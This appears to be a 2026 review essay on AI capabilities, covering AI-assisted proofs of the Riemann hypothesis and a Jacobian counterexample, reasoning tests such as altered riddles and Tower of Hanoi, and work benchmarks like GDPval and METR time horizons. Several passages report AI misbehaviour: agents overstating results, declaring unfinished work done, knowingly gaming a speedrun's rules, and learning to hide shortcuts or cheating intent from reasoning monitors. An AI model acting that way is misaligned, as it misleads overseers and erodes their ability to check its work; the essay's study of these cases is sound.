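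A list of AI's successes can be misleading, because mathematics has thousands of open problems and AI may have solved only the ones that suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't be explained this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that it was the result people most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a good reply, because people picked the problem before they knew AI could solve it. Forecasters didn't think it was easy for AI either. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

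### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant is calculated from a map's derivatives. If it isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point, meaning that no two inputs there give the same output. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible.

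On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X in a casual post that supplied the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He credited his fellow mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to this map:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

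The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A student could check this in an afternoon. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it with Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

Finding the map is much harder, because the determinant of a map this complicated could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) thought it very unlikely that brute force would find such a map, and explained why this one works.

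His explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three different pairs, because any of its three factors can be the linear one, so the multiplication isn't reversible as a whole. It is reversible near any one pair, though, as long as the linear factor and the quadratic have no root in common. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and it's still obvious which one belongs to the linear factor. The conjecture said that polynomial maps of the right kind couldn't be reversible near every point without being reversible as a whole.

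Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic isn't yet a counterexample, because it takes five coefficients to four, and the map has to take three numbers to three numbers. Tao first removes a redundancy, since doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. He then fixes one coefficient of the cubic, which leaves three dimensions on each side. The remaining inputs form a complicated-looking set defined by two equations in five unknowns, but a polynomial change of variables turns it into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could confirm this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

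Mathematicians worked out this account after the announcement, and Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations. The formula alone doesn't show whether Fable used the same reasoning. But the result needed only one good idea, which people had missed for 87 years, and didn't require a vast computer or an enormous proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. The chance that a number near x is prime is roughly 1 in ln x, the natural logarithm of x. Adding up these chances predicts about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the true count differs by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count.

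In August, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude did not solve it but improved a known bound on a related question, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In October, AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November, after months of work with Claude.

Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

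His main example concerns an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who had proved versions of the hypothesis in a simpler setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts how many times over a function is zero at a single point, which involves differentiation. Nobody knows how to differentiate whole numbers, so the method had no obvious equivalent for the original problem. Alpöge and Claude looked for one in theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. They considered a chain of these lifts, with each link imitating one repeated zero. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum of length X, or a thousand links for a sum over a million numbers. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

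It is unclear whether Claude could have done this without Alpöge. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) thinks Alpöge's success with AI comes partly from skill and partly from better models and more computing power, but can't say how much from each. Claude failed in August, when the employee who made the request wasn't a mathematician, but that doesn't prove it needed an expert, because the models also improved in the meantime. Most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. But a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer, as METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out.

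It is harder to attribute the whole run of results to one gifted user. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give different numerical bounds, so they probably use different arguments.

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it after confirming that:

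- the formal statement in their library really is the Riemann hypothesis
- the code compiles
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement
- several independent checkers accept the proof.

The number of checkers matters because AI has become good at finding bugs in proof software, and a model could in theory exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he had never seen an agent try this unless asked, but he had just written a checker to address the worry. The checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The Riemann hypothesis has now been checked more thoroughly than most theorems that mathematicians use every day.

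### A correct proof that experts struggle to read

Software can confirm that a proof is valid without making it easier to understand. The clearest example is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as finding the best answer. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more unless a large class of problems that seem very hard also have fast solutions.

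The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shares her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction, and called it "alien craziness". She also thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. It often cited irrelevant earlier work, and used results without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply. She had to ask Astra what one central component was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

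The construction is strong evidence against the idea that AI only recombines existing techniques, but the writing is well below the standard expected of a graduate student. The Riemann proof has a similar problem. According to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge admitted that his code was full of rubbish, though it compiled. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to extract and explain the proof's ideas. OpenAI's model could produce a proof that no person had managed, but it couldn't, or at least didn't, explain what mattered in it. No program can reliably judge the quality of an explanation, although programs can check proofs.

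### Open-ended research

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think this pattern is general. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A verifiable task has a result that people can check easily and reliably, such as a formal proof. An open-ended task, such as deciding which experiment to run next, has no agreed answer and often no quick way to tell whether the choice was good.

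There are two reasons to expect such a gap. Developers can train a model on verifiable tasks by automatically rewarding it each time it succeeds, millions of times. Automatic checking also makes an unreliable model useful. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, and a proof checker can identify the successful proof. If the same model wrote 500 research proposals and five were excellent, someone would still have to find those five.

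AI research offers some of the best evidence on open-ended work. In InnovationEval, which Owen describes, AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Claude Fable 5, which had helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture less than three months earlier, achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

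In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Some of the agents' mistakes had little to do with technical skill. Research & Development World reports that one agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. Another spent its entire $3,000 budget in a little over two days, with about 100 hours left. When the team repeated one experiment with different software around the model, nearly all the same failures recurred, so the software probably wasn't the cause. Two questions is a tiny sample, and people who have spent months on a problem may judge other work on it strictly.

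Judging research is difficult for AI too. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do as well as that model about 4% of the time, so the model may have had hardly any judgement. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, they scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A result below 50% on so few pairs could easily be bad luck, but the newer models clearly hadn't improved as sharply as models had in mathematics.

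### Whether the gap is growing

These results support Kapoor and colleagues' claim that a gap exists, but they don't fit a simple division between verifiable and open-ended tasks. The agents did badly on InnovationEval even though it has a clear score, since anyone can measure how much a training technique improves a model. The task may be hard because each idea needs an expensive and noisy experiment, whereas a proof checker is quick and always returns the same result. If so, the cost of checking matters as well as whether checking is possible.

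Agents have done better at research tasks that give faster feedback. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, though none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. In another experiment, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 seconds to 1.83. But it also gamed the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade its work by hand. A score doesn't verify a result if the system can score well without doing the intended task.

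The word "growing" is harder to support because it requires comparable measurements of open-ended work over time. Progress in mathematics has been measured this way, and it has been very rapid. Open-ended research has only a few small tests, and they go out of date. Two newer models did better on InnovationEval without fully solving it, but they already knew about the human method, so their results can't show whether AI had become more inventive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. AI may therefore be improving at open-ended work faster than the published tests can detect. The gap currently looks large and has probably widened since 2025, but mostly because AI has improved so much in mathematics.

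Mathematical research isn't fully verifiable either. A checker can confirm a finished proof, but it can't generate a chain of theta lifts or determine whether a half-formed idea is worth another week of work. Claude must have used a kind of taste to choose between promising and hopeless approaches for much of its work with Alpöge. That taste may not carry over to AI safety proposals, where a model has had much less practice and gets no definite verdict at the end.

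### What a superhuman proof shows about general reasoning

The proofs show that AI can reason at or above the level of the best people in at least one demanding field. Tao said in March that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams cautions that the proof is still too long and rough to tell how far its ideas will extend. AI has human-level reasoning if that means the reasoning a good mathematician does at a desk.

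Mathematical ability counts for little under most definitions of AGI. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025 on the ten-domain scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, so proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't raise its score in that domain. Under OpenAI's Charter, mathematical ability counts only as far as it helps with paid work, and very few people are paid to prove theorems. Applying ARC Prize's definition would require knowing how much training and computing a system's proofs took.

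Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematicians who struggled with that could learn, but the results on open-ended research suggest that AI's abilities don't go together as reliably as people's do. Unlike a chess program, though, Claude Fable is a general-purpose model that also writes code and answers questions about hummingbirds. The proofs make it more likely that such models can reason well about other subjects, especially technical ones with dependable feedback, but only tests in those subjects can show how much more likely.

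People also chose the questions. All five famous problems had been open for decades, and mathematicians had already agreed that they were important and stated most of them precisely. Deciding what is worth asking is a large part of research. Moshkovitz imagines a future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas, which AI could help them check and carry out. That future depends on people remaining better than AI at choosing problems. The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is a small sign that they may not remain so, since Claude couldn't do what it was asked but found a related problem it could solve.

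## When a correct answer shows reasoning

A formal proof is unusually good evidence of reasoning because software can check every step. Most tests of AI grade only the final answer, such as a number or a choice from a list. Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences by applying logical principles, and a model can get a final answer right without doing either.

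Someone who says that a model can reason may be making any of three claims, which need different tests:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The model gets the answer | Private questions that its training data can't have included |
| It would also get the answer to a changed version | Pairs of problems that differ in one detail |
| It gets there by valid steps | Checks on the steps it writes and on what happens inside it |

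A look-up table of stored replies could get every question on a known exam right but fail as soon as someone changed a number. A pupil who always multiplies the two numbers in a word problem could handle some of those changes. She would get the right total for six boxes of eight eggs and for seven boxes of nine, without any valid reason for multiplying. But if asked how many of twelve eggs were left after five broke, she would answer 60 instead of 7.

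### Contamination

If a model's training data includes test questions or close variants of them, its score overstates how often it would answer new questions correctly. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can work out half of the other 70. It scores 65, but it would score only about 50 on 100 new questions of the same difficulty.

Comparing models' scores on old and new versions of an exam can help detect whether they saw the questions in training. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People scored higher in 2025, which suggests that the questions were slightly easier, but the models scored lower. A likely explanation is that their training data contained more of the 2024 questions.

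Another way to test for memorisation is to see whether a model can finish a question it has only partly read. *The Riddle Riddle*, a Princeton University study (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models the first 40% of 30 well-known riddles and asked them to continue. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Nobody can work out a riddle's exact wording by reasoning, so the models must have memorised these riddles.

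Private questions prevent this kind of memorisation, but a model may still have trained on thousands of similar problems. Gemini 3 Deep Think seems to have trained on puzzles like those in ARC, though Chollet and colleagues couldn't measure how much this helped. A high score after such training may show skill at one type of problem and little else, even if the training isn't exactly cheating, since students practise on past papers too.

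### Altered problems

The best-known set of altered problems is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did fairly well with new names but worse with new numbers. Some of that drop may have come from harder sums rather than memorised answers.

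Adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, by 17.5 percentage points, and that of the worst-affected model by about 65.

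Those models are long out of date. The riddle study tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on riddles changed so that the remembered answer was wrong. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

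| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | All riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, on average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

In about 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get that riddle right and the altered version wrong. This is strong evidence that the models were often recalling answers. The problem varied by model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop in accuracy, getting 91% right overall.

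The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation, whereas people could take as long as they liked. The researchers also excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew, but kept models' answers to riddles the models had memorised. Asking how something ordinary is possible also suggests that there is a trick, though most people ignored that suggestion.

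### What the riddles measure

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and a test can be valid for people but not for models. Someone who tested inventive thinking with only the genuine riddles would conclude that models were far better at it than people. The results on the altered riddles suggest that the models' scores on the genuine ones partly measured their memory of riddles. The same questions probably measure inventive thinking reasonably well in people who haven't heard them before.

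The altered riddles alone wouldn't be a valid test of flexible reasoning either. A program that took every question literally would do very well on them and badly on the genuine riddles. Both sets are needed to show whether a model can tell which kind of thinking a question requires. Averaging the two scores would hide this, since the models and the people had almost the same overall score despite opposite weaknesses.

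### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Apple paper of June 2025 caused a much larger argument about whether models reason. Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules, so they used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
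- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor can be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell almost to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models started to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping barely helped. The paper concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise.

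*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, correctly points out that Apple marked the models as failing some River Crossing puzzles that were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people.

The reply also argued that long answers exceeded the models' output limits. At ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so a 64,000-token limit makes 13 disks impossible. But most models had collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded this and suggested the models were choosing to stop early. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

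When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models did very well in a small number of trials. They could clearly produce the method, but this program is a standard textbook exercise, so they could have reproduced it from their training data.

One of Apple's results is unaffected by these objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, with near-perfect accuracy, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles were rare online, so the model had seldom seen them in training. A model whose success depends on how common a puzzle is, rather than how hard it is, is probably relying on memory.

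In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini could take even 100 pairs across in a boat for four, though it had trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. Gemini still began to fail at about eight disks, so output limits can't fully explain its failures on that puzzle.

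### Why accuracy collapses so suddenly

A small, constant error rate can make accuracy collapse suddenly as a puzzle requires more moves. The table shows how often a model would solve Tower of Hanoi if it had the same chance of getting each move right and one mistake ruined the answer.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% accurate per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
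| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost never | 2% |

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in accuracy. They treat a sharp drop as a sign of pattern matching because they assume that real reasoning would get worse gradually. But the formula behind this table, which they also give, predicts a sharp drop for any system that makes occasional mistakes, including a careful person.

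With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves, but with ten disks it made more than 100 moves without a mistake. Random slips at a constant rate would give similar results at the same point in both puzzles, so the model must have been doing something different on the larger one.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used error correction to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. They asked fairly small models, without extended reasoning, for each move separately and repeated the question until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. The researchers had divided the task into steps themselves, so the result shows that models can carry out a plan reliably, but not that they can make one. Much of the credit belongs to the people who designed the software, as with the special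 harnesses for ARC-AGI-3.

Voting doesn't work when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the winning strategy for Checker Jumping and found that its errors were concentrated on a few moves. It usually chose the right move but then wrote down one blue checker too many in a long row of identical ones. This is a real weakness, but it has little to do with logic. Pushkin and Abbé improved the model's results by having it predict eight moves ahead from several positions and comparing the predictions. It then succeeded in 80% of attempts with 17 checkers on each side, which takes 323 moves.

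In some failures, the model gives up on writing out the answer. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) used other models to look for remarks that an answer would be too long to write out. Such remarks appeared in 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures on Tower of Hanoi and 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's. These figures are rough, because the judging models disagreed with people in about a fifth of cases. Giving up was also sometimes correct. The paper estimates that Claude needs 25 tokens per move, so a 12-disk answer would take about 102,000 tokens, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit.

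Some newer models don't collapse on longer problems. On one set of logic problems in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect as the problems grew, and GPT-5.2 declined only a little more. Older models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest ones. None of these studies tested models released since the summer of 2026, so the problem sizes at which they found a collapse are probably out of date.

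### Whether written reasoning is the real reasoning

The steps a reasoning model writes out may not show how it reached its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

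Written reasoning can still be useful. The written steps are more likely to be part of how a model reaches its answer when the problem is too hard to solve without them. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it probably can't multiply two 20-digit numbers that way.

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly trained the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, which made the reasoning look better than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Bowen Baker and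 colleagues at OpenAI found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating.

Researchers can also look for reasoning steps inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, a step the model would not need if it linked Dallas directly to Austin. When they replaced this activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because changing the step changed the answer as valid reasoning would.

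The same study found a case in which the model's method was sound but its explanation was false. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total at roughly 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. A false account of the steps therefore doesn't prove that the steps were bad. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their technique for tracing the model's steps gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

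### People make similar mistakes

People give false accounts of their reasoning too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everybody denied that it had affected their choice.

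People also fail altered problems. In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task* (1982), Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which of four cards they would turn over to check a rule. Hardly any students chose correctly when the rule was about letters and numbers, but nearly three-quarters did when a rule with the same logic said that beer drinkers must be over 19.

Psychologists concluded only that the students reasoned much better about familiar situations, not that they couldn't reason. A drop in a model's score on altered problems is hard to interpret unless people have tried the same problems. The riddle study is more useful here than *GSM-Symbolic* because it also tested people, who made the opposite mistake.

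### What would count as evidence against reasoning

An occasional slip in a long answer is weak evidence against reasoning, and so is a false explanation, since people who can reason do both. Four other results would be much stronger evidence:

- The model's score falls sharply after a change that makes the problem no harder, such as new names.
- Its wrong answers to altered problems are the right answers to the originals.
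- Its success depends on how common a problem is online, not on how many steps it takes.
- Its answer stays the same when researchers change the internal step that supposedly produced it.

The altered riddles come close to the second of these results for models without extended reasoning, and River Crossing gave some evidence of the third for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But each result applies only to a particular model and kind of problem. A model might recall the answer to a riddle but work out the answer to a geometry problem, so it is more useful to ask where it reasons reliably than whether it can reason at all.

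## Tests built from professional work

A model that reasons well about puzzles may still be of little use to an employer. Several groups have tried to measure usefulness more directly by giving AI the kind of work people do for a living and comparing the results with a professional's.

### GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's test of computer-based professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose the five or so occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

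Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For example, a retail manager's task might be to build a revenue forecast from sales files. Each task comes with a professional's finished work, which the paper calls the deliverable. The published results cover 220 of the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average.

To grade a task, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks unlabelled deliverables from a person and one or more models. This takes well over an hour. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of nine judgments per task for each model.

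The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. A model as good as the professionals would score somewhat more than 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good professionals tied on 10% of tasks, each would win or tie 55% of the time. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which probably puts it above the professionals on these tasks. OpenAI gave no GDPval figure for Astra.

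A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other professionals reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of the time, so a catastrophic result would occur in roughly one task in 55. However, the reviewers preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of the ratings. Professionals often disagree about quality, and two graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

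Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save if a professional checked its work and redid anything unsatisfactory:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, checking its work took 109 minutes, and a professional needed 404 minutes to do the task alone. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so if a professional redoes the other 61% of tasks, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes per task. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional without counting checking and redone work, but only 1.12 times as fast with them included. The older GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have made the work slower. The formula is slightly biased against AI because it ignores the checking that people's work often needs, but it also ignores the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

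### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index mostly uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, whereas GDPval's professionals wrote their tasks for the test. To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They kept 240 projects after filtering, in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000. All but ten of the projects are private, to prevent contamination.

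An AI agent receives the client's brief and any files, and must produce finished work. Three people compare this work with the freelancer's version. The agent passes if a majority think that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Its automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It passed mainly on cheaper projects, earning $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Many of the agents' failures were basic. About 18% of deliverables had problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 36% were incomplete. For example, a client who wanted an eight-minute video received one lasting eight seconds. The agents did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

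Scores then rose quickly. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable's score is more than 16 times the best result from 13 months earlier. Fable still failed nearly three in five projects, so a client would need a freelancer for most of the work.

The original freelancer's work passes automatically because it is the standard, but a second freelancer would probably fail to match it on some projects. So the human level on this test is probably below 100%. Without a second freelancer's score, it is hard to say how far below human level 41.3% is.

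The judging may also have become harder. In 2025 the judges spent about 11 minutes on each evaluation and agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed, and two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI's work became more complex.

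### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can run, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

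METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, for example, the task counts as two hours. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results. One way to write the curve is:

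P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. That probability is 50% when t equals h, and the 80% horizon is the value of t at which it is 80%.

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on the forum LessWrong. A b of about 0.8 fits both. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of very roughly 30 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. But an employer clearly couldn't rely on GPT-5 to complete a two-hour task unsupervised.

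By 2026, METR's test could no longer reliably measure the leading models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so that model's 50% horizon was probably around 16 hours or more. In June, METR (2026) ran the newer Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. The extrapolation estimates METR's results from a general index of AI capability, so it is much less dependable than the GPT-5 figures.

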